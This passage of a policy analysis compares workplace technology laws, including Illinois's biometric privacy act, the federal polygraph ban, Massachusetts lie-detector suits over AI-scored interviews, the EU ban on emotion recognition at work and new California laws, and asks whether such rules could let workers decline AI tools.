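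Anyone drafting a similar law for AI tools would have to decide what counts as one violation. Suppose the law forbade managers to press staff to use an optional chatbot and set damages at $1,000 per violation. A company that sent 500 workers a weekly reminder for a year would owe $26 million if each reminder to each worker counted as a violation, but $500,000 if all the reminders to one worker counted as a single violation. Illinois took 16 years to settle this question, which its drafters could have settled with one sentence in the original law.

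### The people who count the suits

No public body seems to publish a full count of these cases, so the figures come from people with an interest in the subject. The longest series is from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies against class actions. It counted fewer than 60 new class actions in 2017 and more than 300 every year from 2019 to 2024, with a peak of 427 in 2024. In 2025 the count fell by about 65%, to 150. Legal Newsline, which the legal-reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce founded, reported an impossible fall of "nearly 185%", apparently because it divided the drop of 277 by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one.

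Fensom and colleagues work for Analysis Group, a consultancy that sells economic analysis for lawsuits. They found 909 cases in federal court between January 2015 and September 2024, 58% of them brought by workers. Of the workers' cases, 83% involved fingerprints. The data exclude cases that stayed in state court, where records are patchier. Most class actions under the act start in state court and reach federal court only because the company moves them there, so a federal count partly reflects companies' legal tactics.

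The Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, reported in 2023 that 88% of suits under the act concerned timekeeping at work. Its members include firms that consumers have sued over face recognition, so it benefits if the act seems to produce payroll disputes that have little to do with privacy. The figure may still be about right. Perhaps it is higher than the 58% in federal court because timeclock suits against small employers are more likely to stay in state court.

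These interests matter more for the explanations than for the counts, which others can check against court files. Duane Morris attributes the fall in new suits largely to the 2024 amendment, which is plausible because a suit is now worth much less. But lawyers also rushed to file between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, as Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reports. Some suits that would have come in 2025 therefore came in 2024. If 100 suits moved in this way, the underlying fall was from 327 to 250, or about 24%. The rush can't explain the whole fall, because the two years averaged about 289 suits, fewer than in any year since 2019.

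Better compliance may also explain the drop in suits. Workers have five years to sue under the act. If most employers introduced release forms soon after the Rosenbach ruling in January 2019, claims over their earlier violations would have started to expire in large numbers around 2024 and 2025, and suits would have fallen even without the amendment. Researchers could check this by looking at when the scans in each new complaint began.

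New suits rose from fewer than 60 in 2017 to more than 300 in 2019, the year workers learned that they did not have to prove harm. After the court decided in 2023 to count every scan, they rose by only 15%, from 362 to 417. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says that many suits from this period asked for payment per scan. But many of them might have been filed anyway. Workers' ability to claim a sum without proving a loss therefore seems to do more to get a law used than the chance of an enormous sum. This is a rough inference, since lawyers may already have sued the most obvious targets by 2023.

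### What workers receive

Payments to individual workers are modest. People who clocked in by hand or fingerprint scan at ITS Technologies & Logistics between 2017 and 2024 can claim about $964 each if they post a claim form by 4 December 2026 (Levine (2026), in *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*). A $635,160 settlement with ZK Technology over timeclocks at the airport services company Alliance Ground offers workers an estimated $800 to $2,000 each (Levine (2026), in *ZK Technology BIPA Settlement*). These sums are close to what people received, or could at most have received, in the federal genetic cases against Founders Pavilion and Dollar General. But the Illinois act has produced more cases, and companies agreed to pay more than $206 million to settle class actions under it in 2024 and $136.6 million in 2025, by Duane Morris's count.

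Lawyers receive much more than workers do. Legal Newsline reports a Chamber of Progress estimate that their fees averaged $11.5 million and totaled hundreds of millions. The average can't be per lawsuit, because thousands of suits at that rate would have produced tens of billions. It may be the average for a few dozen large settlements, or for each law firm. The fees are why lawyers took on workers with $1,000 claims, though critics see them as proof that the act mostly benefits lawyers.

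Class actions also help workers who are reluctant to sue their current employer, as many seem to have been under the federal genetic law. Under the Illinois act, one person can sue on behalf of thousands of colleagues, who never have to confront their employer and need only fill in a form years later. Cothron was still working for White Castle when she sued.

Union members have had less success. In Walton v. Roosevelt University (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that federal labour law blocked a union member's suit over a hand scanner, because the union's contract gave management broad control over the workplace. Workers under such contracts have to use the contract's grievance procedure instead. Federal law could also block union members from suing under a state law on AI tools, even where non-union workers could sue.

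Workers can also sue the companies that supply the technology. Kronos, which makes timeclocks, paid $15.3 million in 2022 to settle with workers who had scanned their fingerprints at many employers. Courts have disagreed about how far this liability extends, and have dismissed some claims against companies that provided only software or cloud storage.

### Did employers drop the scanners or add a form?

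The few cases with evidence suggest that employers kept scanning workers and added a consent form. White Castle, by Cothron's account, kept its fingerprint system and began asking for consent in 2018. At Universal Intermodal, a trucking company in one of the cases decided with Clay's, some workers in the class may have signed consent forms (Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*). The Alliance Ground settlement covers scans up to August 2026, so workers there were apparently still clocking in with a finger or face 18 years after the act passed.

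This evidence is thin, and it comes from employers that were sued. A company that threw out its scanners in 2009 would probably not appear in any court record. Fensom and colleagues found that suits over fingerprints fell between 2020 and 2022 while suits over faces and voices rose. But they point out that people were avoiding shared surfaces during the pandemic, so the change is little evidence of the law's effect.

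The act's incentives lead to the same conclusion as the cases. A company whose 100 workers each scanned a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, without signed consent would have committed 100,000 violations a year under the Cothron ruling. At the lower rate, the damages would have been $100 million. The company could stop the violations by replacing the timeclock or by having the workers sign a form. The act allows either, and damages push employers towards the cheaper option, which is the form. Once the workers have signed and the company follows the other rules, larger damages for unconsented scans give it no further reason to remove the scanner.

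Consumer companies seem to have reacted differently. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois suit over its photo tagging, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the system worldwide. The company cited wider public concern about face recognition, so the act may have been only one reason. Unlike employers, these companies could not make people sign a release as a condition of keeping their jobs. If Illinois had denied employers that option, more of them might have gone back to badges.

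No one seems to have measured how many Illinois employers used scanners before and after 2019, how many workers refused to sign, or what happened to those who refused. Timeclock makers could answer part of this from their sales records by comparing the share of fingerprint models among clocks sold in Illinois and in neighbouring Indiana, which has no similar law for workers. If the share fell by ten points in Illinois after the Rosenbach ruling and by two points in Indiana, the act would seem to have kept scanners out of some workplaces. If it fell equally in both states, the act's main effect was probably more paperwork. Refusals would be harder to study, because a worker who leaves rather than sign may give no reason.

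### Texas and Washington leave it to the attorney general

Employers' allies in the Illinois legislature have tried to end private lawsuits under the act. One bill introduced in 2021 would have removed the right to sue and put the Department of Labor in charge of most complaints against employers. Another, *HB1764*, would have let only the attorney general enforce the act, and only where a violation had caused actual harm. Neither became law. Texas and Washington have systems close to those the bills proposed.

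Texas passed its biometric law in 2009. Before a company captures a fingerprint or face scan for a commercial purpose, it must inform people and get their consent, though not necessarily in writing. Employers seem to be covered, since the law sets a deadline for them to destroy prints taken for security. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, five times the highest sum in Illinois, but only the attorney general can seek it. The first known lawsuit was filed in 2022 against Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion over biometric and other privacy claims, a settlement that Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* lists as a lesson for companies. There appears to be no known Texas case against an employer over a timeclock.

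Washington's 2017 law does even less for workers. It applies when a company enrols someone's biometric data in a database for a commercial purpose, which the law defines mainly as selling or sharing the data for unrelated marketing. It also excludes security uses, so an ordinary fingerprint timeclock probably falls outside it. A newer state law on health data also covers biometric data and lets individuals sue. Fensom and colleagues thought it might set off another wave of class actions, but it does not protect people acting as employees. Washington's 2026 implant law, by contrast, lets workers sue.

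| | Illinois (2008) | Texas (2009) | Washington (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must do first | Give written notice and get a written release | Inform the person and get consent | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Does it cover timeclocks? | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Who can enforce it? | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |
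| Sum per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, once per person | Up to $25,000 | Penalties under state consumer law |
| Known cases against employers | Hundreds or more | None | None |

Texas recovered about $2.8 billion from two public enforcement settlements, roughly eight times what Duane Morris counted in Illinois class settlements for 2024 and 2025 combined. But the money went to the state, and both defendants were among the largest companies in the world. An attorney general who has to choose between cases can get more money and attention by suing Meta than by suing a trucking firm. Private lawyers look for cases that are easy to prove, and a case against an employer that used a biometric timeclock without getting signed releases is among the easiest.

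The three laws also differ in what they require, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to who enforces them. Illinois lawyers had also sued Facebook and Google before Texas did, so private suits may have made the public ones easier. Still, Texas employers have had a duty to get consent for 17 years, and there is no public sign that anyone has enforced it against them. If only the attorney general could enforce a state's law on AI tools, the state would most likely bring a large case against a famous employer some years later. It would most likely bring none for the staff of a 50-person insurance office whose manager grades them on how often they open the chatbot.

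## Does a ban end the pressure or move it? The polygraph law

The Illinois employers that workers sued seem mostly to have kept their scanners and added a form. An employer facing a ban can't do that, but it may be able to switch to a lawful substitute that serves the same purpose. The implant laws provide little evidence of whether employers do this, because employers had no implant programmes to replace. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 provides more, because Congress passed it after lie detector tests had become common at work, which allows a comparison of what employers did before and after.

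The law seems to have ended most lie detector testing by private employers. Written honesty tests spread at about the same time, but nobody measured how much of their growth the ban caused.

### Employers may not even suggest a test

A polygraph records a person's heart activity, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner looks for reactions that might accompany a lie, but fear or anger can also cause them.

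Under the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, most private employers may not "require, request, suggest, or cause" a worker or job applicant to take a lie detector test. None of the implant laws includes "suggest", which would probably cover a manager who merely remarks that a polygraph would settle the matter.

Employers also may not dismiss, discipline, refuse to promote or threaten anyone for declining a test. They may not use, accept or ask about test results either. If a cashier under suspicion pays for a private test and passes, the employer can't consider the result. This is hard on the cashier, but it means colleagues who decline a test don't look guilty by comparison.

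The polygraph law exempts government employers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement for Information Collections* (2023) lists the other exemptions. The federal government may test some contractors' staff who do national security work. Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may test some applicants and employees, and armoured-car, alarm and guard companies may test some applicants. Any other employer may ask a worker to take a polygraph only while investigating a theft or similar loss in which it reasonably suspects that worker was involved.

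An employer investigating a loss must give the worker written notice of the incident and its reasons for wanting to test that person. The test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five a day, which makes it expensive to test a whole shift. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sex or union activity, and the worker can stop the test at any time. Before punishing a worker, the employer must have evidence besides the test result and must give the worker the examiner's written conclusions, the questions and the charts.

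The Department of Labor enforces the law and can fine an employer up to $26,262 for each violation, even if the employer only suggested a test, according to J. J. Keller's *§801.42 Civil money penalties* (2026). Workers can also sue within three years for remedies such as reinstatement, promotion and lost pay, as J. J. Keller's *Fact Sheet 36* explains. But the law sets no fixed sum for a worker who was asked to take a test and lost nothing.

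Two cases show that a worker's freedom to refuse a test does little to protect an employer. West Valley Ear, Nose and Throat, a medical clinic in Phoenix, repeatedly found cash missing and asked five employees to take polygraph tests. The U.S. Department of Labor decided that the clinic had not met the conditions for testing employees during a loss investigation, and an administrative law judge ordered it to pay $15,000, or $3,000 for each employee.

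Polkey v. Transtecs (2005) involved a contractor that ran the mailroom at a navy base in Florida. After someone opened mail there, the company asked its mailroom staff to take polygraph tests. A federal appeals court held that access to the mail did not make a worker a reasonable suspect. It also held that a request alone can break the law, even if no test follows and the worker suffers nothing for refusing.

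There seem to be no published yearly totals of the department's polygraph cases, so it is hard to tell how often employers still ask.

### A fall of at least three quarters

In the 1980s Congress relied on an estimate from its science advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, that more than 2 million polygraph tests were given each year, three times as many as ten years earlier. FindLaw puts the figure at 4 million, with 70% to 80% of the tests used for hiring. Neither figure seems to come from a full count.

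The Department of Labor estimated in 2023 that employers give 164,000 polygraph tests a year under the law's exemptions, including 85,000 in loss investigations. To work out how much time employers spend on the required paperwork, the department assumed that 82,000 of them give two tests each, and it did not count actual tests. The estimate leaves out illegal tests and those that governments give their own staff.

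If these figures are right, testing fell by about 92% from the lower starting point or 96% from the higher one. Even if the true number were three times the department's estimate, the fall from 2 million would be about 75%. The older figures may include government tests, which remained legal, and that would exaggerate the fall. But the change is so large that the law very probably caused most of it, especially since testing had been growing quickly until then.

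The polygraph law fits poorly with the argument that legislatures must act before a practice spreads. By 1988 many employers had made polygraphs part of hiring, and examiners made a living from them. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that a ban at that stage would be slow and expensive to impose, but private employers gave up most of their testing. They may have found this easier because they could buy a substitute that sellers said did the same job.

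### From the polygraph to the questionnaire

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) examined that substitute. Honesty tests, also called integrity tests, are questionnaires meant to identify applicants likely to steal or misbehave in other ways, such as abusing sick leave. Some include direct questions, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others include questions whose purpose is hidden, such as how often applicants blush or make their beds.

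The federal law covers polygraphs and "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" that an employer uses to judge honesty. An ordinary questionnaire is not such a device, so employers could keep asking applicants about their honesty on paper.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used honesty tests, mainly to choose shop assistants and other less-skilled staff. It reported that the polygraph ban had given the tests a boost, and that many people believed it had renewed employers' interest in them. FindLaw cites an estimate of up to 5 million honesty tests a year by 1990. By its figures, employers gave job applicants about 3 million polygraphs a year before the ban, so honesty tests may have reached more applicants in 1990 than polygraphs once had.

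That does not show that the ban caused the growth. Honesty tests had existed since the 1920s, and employers had other reasons to buy them. Machines could score them cheaply, and some employers hoped screening would protect them from lawsuits over hiring dangerous staff. More importantly, there seems to be no good figure for how many honesty tests employers gave just before the ban. The ban could have added at most about 1 million tests a year if employers were already giving 4 million in 1987, but as many as 4 million if they were giving 1 million. The Office of Technology Assessment warned Congress that there was little data on how widely employers used the tests.

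Publishers' old sales records could help show whether the federal polygraph ban led employers to use honesty tests instead. Several states had already banned or restricted polygraph screening, so the federal law changed less there. If sales of honesty tests after 1988 grew much faster in the other states, the federal ban would probably explain the difference.

The shift from polygraphs to written honesty tests would matter less if the written tests did less harm. They spare applicants the sensors and the interrogation, but applicants can still lose a job because a doubtful test marks them as dishonest. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed studies in which employers hired everyone who took an honesty test and then recorded who was caught stealing. Of those who failed the test, 73% to 97% were never caught. In other research, 30% to 60% of people failed. If 400 of 1,000 applicants failed,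 these figures would mean that 292 to 388 of them would not have been caught stealing if hired.

Test publishers replied that most theft goes undetected, so some people who failed may have stolen without being caught. They also pointed to studies of other misconduct, where the results looked better. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the research, most of which publishers had done themselves, was too weak to show that the tests reliably predict dishonesty, but it did not conclude that they don't work. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991), in *Integrity Testing*, objected that the office's report might mislead businesses and state legislatures. Jones worked for London House, which published one of the tests.

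Honesty tests may be worse than a polygraph in one respect. Their publishers say a person's score changes little over time. If so, an honest applicant who fails at one shop will probably fail at every other shop that uses the same test, whereas an unlucky interview affects only one application.

### Massachusetts and the AI interview

Massachusetts closed the loophole that had allowed honesty tests. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 19B* forbids employers from requesting a lie detector test, which it defines as any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that an examiner uses to help detect deception or judge honesty. Unlike the federal law, it protects people applying to be police officers. Workers can't waive its protection, and they can sue for at least $500 per violation. Every job application must also include a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful, a requirement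 that Littler dates to 1986.

According to FindLaw, Rhode Island chose a milder rule that lets employers use honesty tests, but not as the primary basis for a decision.

The Massachusetts definition was decades old when lawyers applied it to AI. In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS, which had him record a video interview through HireVue, a company that sells hiring software. Legal Dive reported that he did not get the job and later learned that HireVue had used software from another company, Affectiva, to analyse his face. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, HireVue had promoted its interviews partly as a way to assess honesty. Baker's *Second Amended Complaint* alleged that the interview was a lie detector test, that he would have refused it if he had known, and that CVS never gave him the required notice.

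CVS failed to have the case thrown out in October 2023 (Manganis, 2023, *CVS Can't Defeat Job Seeker's AI Lie Detector Claim*). It then argued that applicants could not sue over a missing notice and that the omission had not harmed Baker. Judge Patti Saris disagreed. She accepted that the notice would not have told Baker that this interview was a lie detector test, but thought it would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024) reported in February that Baker could pursue all his claims.

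Baker settled in July 2024. Law360 (2024) described the deal as covering only his individual claims, so other applicants apparently received nothing from it. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether an AI-scored interview is a lie detector.

Other applicants soon sued. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, counted dozens of proposed class actions over about two years, against retailers, drinks companies, defence contractors and others. Employers have since won most of the known rulings.

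The most important of these concerned another HireVue interview, at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion. The judge accepted that a HireVue interview could be a lie detector test if an employer used it as one, but the applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had not shown that JPMorgan did. The interview's scores could also serve many lawful purposes. The judge thought that an employer who gave an ordinary IQ test because it believed people with certain scores were liars would probably be breaking the law, even if the belief was unfounded. Saint Cyr appealed, and *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026) reports that the appeals judges also seemed to doubt his claim at a hearing in July 2026.

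An applicant can see the camera but not how the employer uses the score, so proving the employer's purpose is about as hard as proving why a manager passed someone over for promotion.

Applicants have also struggled to sue over the missing notice alone. In November 2025 a state judge dismissed such claims against Nike, Walmart and two other retailers, reasoning that none of them used lie detectors, so the omission had harmed no one. Murphy (2025), in *Judge*, quotes a lawyer who feared that employers would feel free to leave the notice out. The Massachusetts law and the Illinois biometric law both let a person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, but the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that a person can be aggrieved without suffering any harm beyond the violation itself.

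In February 2026 another judge rejected the claim that AT&T had given applicants a lie detector test by telling them to answer an assessment honestly (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026). But two weeks later a federal judge let Justin Korn's case against Amazon continue. Amazon had asked Korn to complete a "workstyle assessment" and warned that it could detect "suspicious behavior", such as plagiarism or outside help (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims*, 2026). Being caught could also affect an applicant's future applications to Amazon, according to HR Dive.

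Korn has not yet proved anything, but the case shows how much a broad definition might cover. If software that detects cheating counts as a lie detector, employers in Massachusetts might not be able to check whether an applicant had a chatbot complete the assessment, which the legislators who wrote the definition almost certainly did not intend.

### Banning a device or a purpose

The two laws treat the same hiring methods quite differently.

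| What the employer uses | Federal law | Massachusetts law |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Banned, with exemptions | Banned |
| Paper honesty test | Allowed | Banned |
| AI-scored video interview | Unclear; banned at most if used to judge honesty | Banned if used to judge honesty |
| Software that detects cheating in an online assessment | Probably allowed | Unclear while the Amazon case continues |

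The federal law also mentions purpose, but only for polygraphs and similar devices. Workers and investigators can easily recognise a polygraph, which probably helped the ban work, but an employer can pursue the same purpose by other means. The Massachusetts definition covers substitutes that nobody had invented when the legislature wrote it, but it gives employers a reason to describe their purpose differently. Fisher Phillips advises employers to document what each AI tool is for, tie its scores to the job, and avoid vendors that advertise "honesty scoring", but a company could do all of this and keep using the same tool.

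By 1990, publishers of honesty tests had similarly begun to present them as predictors of "counterproductive" behaviour in general, including lateness and absence, and some denied that their products were integrity tests at all. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a simple definition could identify the tests fairly.

A ban that listed specific AI tools would soon be out of date because the tools change so quickly, but a ban defined by purpose would be no easier to write. Employers used polygraphs to judge honesty, and a state can forbid them to do that by machine or questionnaire without stopping them from running a business. De Stefano cites the polygraph law as a model for banning the collection of data on workers' brains and emotions, where a legislature can also name the purpose it wants to stop. But employers who push staff to use AI mostly want to get more work done, which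 no legislature would forbid.

The parts of the polygraph law that transfer best to workplace AI forbid employers to use test results or to punish anyone who declines the test. These rules don't depend on how the law defines a lie detector. A legislature could similarly forbid employers to use records of who opened an optional AI tool in pay decisions, or to punish staff for declining it. Neither rule would need a list of products or a finding about the employer's purpose.

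### What an employer gives up

The polygraph ban may also have worked because obeying it was cheap. An employer that cares only about money will break a ban when:

value of the banned practice − value of the best lawful substitute > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a retailer values a polygraph at $60 per applicant and a questionnaire at $50. It would lose $10 per applicant by obeying the ban, so with a penalty of $26,262, a 1 in 2,600 chance of being caught would be enough to make it comply. Now suppose a software company believes that pressing staff to use AI is worth $5,000 a year per worker, and that only offering them the tool is worth $3,000. It would lose $2,000 per worker by obeying a ban on that pressure, so with the same penalty the chance of being caught would have to be about 1 in 13.

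These figures are invented, and many companies obey laws without calculating the odds. But mandates like Shopify's suggest that employers value AI use far more than they valued polygraphs, which few treated as central to the business. The fall in polygraph testing is therefore weak evidence that employers would as readily stop pressing staff to use AI, unless the law left them a substitute they liked nearly as much.

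The most likely substitute is a higher output target. An insurer barred from grading claims handlers on how often they open the chatbot could ask each of them to process 30 claims a day, when most people manage 20 without it. Some handlers would be better off, because they could meet the target however they liked and would no longer have to open the chatbot just to be recorded as using it. Those who could not reach 30 without AI would be under the same pressure to use it as before, and a law against suggesting the tool or penalising refusal would probably not help them.

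## Does a rule about bodies and monitoring fit AI tools?

The polygraph law dealt with a machine that checks workers' bodies for signs of lying. The European Union and California have since banned AI that checks workers for signs of emotion. Both bans cover only AI that employers use on workers, so neither would help an employee who doesn't want to write letters with a chatbot. To protect that employee, a legislature would have to show that AI tools share the features that made implants, genetic tests and scanners seem to need special rules.

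### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned "the use of AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It also forbids companies to put such systems on the market, so a software firm can break the law before any employer uses its product. The only exception is for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

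*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives two main reasons for the ban on emotion recognition at work. The software may not work, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers are poorly placed to object. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, treats this imbalance of power as the more important reason.

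A worker's agreement makes no difference, because the ban has no exception for consent. EU legislators did include one in a newer part of Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI-made sexual images of identifiable people only if the person shown has not freely consented (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For the workplace, legislators seem to have accepted the argument that consent is too unreliable to count.

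In the Commission's examples, a call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, but it may track whether customers are. It may also use these tools to train staff, as long as the results are not shared with HR and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The ban also protects job applicants and people on probation, and it applies to software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if the aim is to prevent conflict.

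The Commission reads the exception narrowly. An employer can't claim a medical reason for monitoring stress in general, or for software that looks for burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so catching thieves doesn't qualify. The ban doesn't cover a system that warns a driver who is nodding off, because tiredness is a physical state rather than an emotion.

The largest gap is that the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm but not the words typed. An employer may therefore use AI to infer from the wording of an email that an employee is angry, but not from how hard the employee hit the keys. Employers could respond to the ban by switching from analysing webcam footage to analysing emails.

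Other limits are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also detect emotions. It also doubts that the ban covers intentions, such as a supposed plan to resign that software infers from someone's face. The Commission thinks the ban does cover intentions, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine for breaking it appears to have been made public so far. In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned uses of AI. The agency enforces the emotion ban in Denmark along with several others, and telemarketing was among the trades it inspected. The bigger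 test of the EU's AI rules concerns incidents at AI labs, not employers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The best-known action against emotion reading at work was taken under general privacy law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. It ordered the bank to stop, and stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position. Sceptics of early bans can fairly say that existing law dealt with this case three years before the special ban took effect. But the authority had to weigh the bank's interests against those of its staff. Under the new ban it would no longer have to do this for staff, though it still would for customers, whom the ban doesn't cover.

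### What California signed on 30 September 2026

California's AB 1883 is shorter and in some ways broader. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to collect neural data or for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California statute that doesn't set its own.

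The first rule's ban on predicting emotions extends beyond biometric data, although Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on predicting them from biometric data. The statute defines a surveillance tool as almost anything, other than a person watching, that collects employees' data, activities or communications. California law would probably prohibit AI that scans staff messages for signs of anger, which the EU allows.

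Read literally, the definition also covers many AI tools. An employer-supplied chatbot collects employees' communications, and it may well detect that a worker sounds upset and soften its reply. The law forbids using a tool "for" recognising emotions, but an employer that bought the chatbot to draft letters could say that this was not its purpose. Legislators probably did not consider this case. It resembles the Future of Privacy Forum's question about meeting software, and both will come up more often as assistants get better at detecting users' emotions.

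Neural data is information from measuring the activity of the brain or other nerves. Hardly any employers are known to collect it, so this half of AB 1883 is an anticipatory ban like the implant laws. It goes further than the EU rule, which bars employers from using a brain sensor to infer emotions but might still let them use one to measure concentration. It also goes further than earlier state laws. Colorado and California both added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but Colorado's law doesn't protect people acting as employees, and California's covers workers but mainly lets them see, delete or limit the use of what a company holds.

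The neural rule could one day apply to a tool that people work with. Meta sells smart glasses with a wristband that detects electrical signals from muscles to let the wearer control the display with small finger movements. If an employer issued these to warehouse staff, a court might have to decide whether muscle signals count as nerve activity and whether the wristband counts as a surveillance tool.

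AB 1883 has two exemptions. One covers work on aircraft, defence and space, but only where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. The other, for safety, is unclearly worded. The section "does not prohibit" a tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An April 2026 analysis by the California Assembly described a version that exempted safety tools only if they did not infer emotions. The final text omits that condition, so an employer could argue that safety tools may now infer emotions. A call centre, for example, might describe its anger monitor as protection against workplace violence.

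The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. An earlier version let workers sue, but Senate amendments removed that right, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. Workers may still be able to sue, because one sentence still refers to an employee recovering the penalty and a separate California statute lets workers sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. The text also doesn't explain what counts as one violation, a question that took Illinois 16 years to settle. An employer that scored 200 workers' voices every day for a year might owe $100,000 or many times that.

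Legislators narrowed AB 1883 as it moved through the California legislature. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883* (2026) shows that in May the bill still limited gait analysis and facial recognition. Legislators also narrowed a companion law, AB 1331. Earlier wording covered break rooms, locker rooms and off-duty hours, but the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) stops employers only from monitoring staff in bathrooms. Legislators could pass these laws by large majorities once the laws no longer covered the kinds of monitoring that employers already do.

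The third law, SB 947, limits decisions rather than tools. From 1 July 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies mainly on one, a human must check the decision against other evidence, and the employer must notify the worker in writing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 version that also required employers to notify workers before using such systems. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that he thought this too burdensome. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards.

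SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. Such a rule would have helped the applicants who sued over AI interviews in Massachusetts, because they couldn't see how the employer had used their scores.

The law might occasionally help someone who avoids AI. If software gave each employee an "AI adoption score" and a company dismissed the lowest scorers, a human would have to corroborate each dismissal. But a manager could confirm that the employee hadn't used the tool and then dismiss them. The law doesn't seem to cover lower ratings and missed promotions, which are more common kinds of pressure, unless the employer uses them as discipline.

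### Does any of this let a worker decline a tool?

None of these laws gives workers a right to refuse an AI tool. The parts that California's legislators dropped would not have created one either, since they concerned gait, faces and off-duty surveillance. The closest provision in the three California laws is in AB 1331, which gives employees "the right to leave behind workplace surveillance tools" when they enter a bathroom. Oklahoma's bill on refusing manufactured products is broader, but it is far from clear that a court would count a chatbot as a manufactured product.

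Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer. It says that people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to override its output. High-risk systems include AI that sorts job applicants or helps decide promotions, so a recruiter assigned to oversee one could set aside its ranking and read the applications. But the rule exists mainly to protect the applicants, and it doesn't forbid the employer from giving the recruiter a poor rating for being slow. An amending package has also postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

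### Five features compared

Some of the older laws protected the body, while others dealt with data that a person can't change or with monitoring that continues after people go home. The comparison with AI tools fits some of these concerns better than others.

| | Microchip implant | Fingerprint timeclock | Emotion-reading AI | Chatbot or coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it enter or read the body? | Enters it | Reads it | Usually reads it | No, with rare exceptions |
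| Can the worker undo it? | Yes, by minor surgery | Not if someone copies the print | Not the readings already taken | Can stop using it, but may have lost some skill |
| Does it reach outside working hours? | Yes, near a reader | The stored print remains | Sometimes, through a home webcam | Sometimes, on a laptop or phone |
| What does it record? | An identifying number | A permanent identifier | Guesses about feelings | Questions, drafts and how often someone uses it |
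| Is it part of doing the job? | No | No | Rarely | Often |

The comparison fails most plainly on the body, because the argument that an employer may not bargain over a worker's body doesn't apply to a program on a screen. Supporters could try to extend the argument to the mind, and they have a little evidence. In a 2023 experiment with 1,506 people, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that a writing assistant built to favour one side of a question shifted what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. But employees already spend much of the day writing what their employer wants, and few laws treat this as an invasion of their minds.

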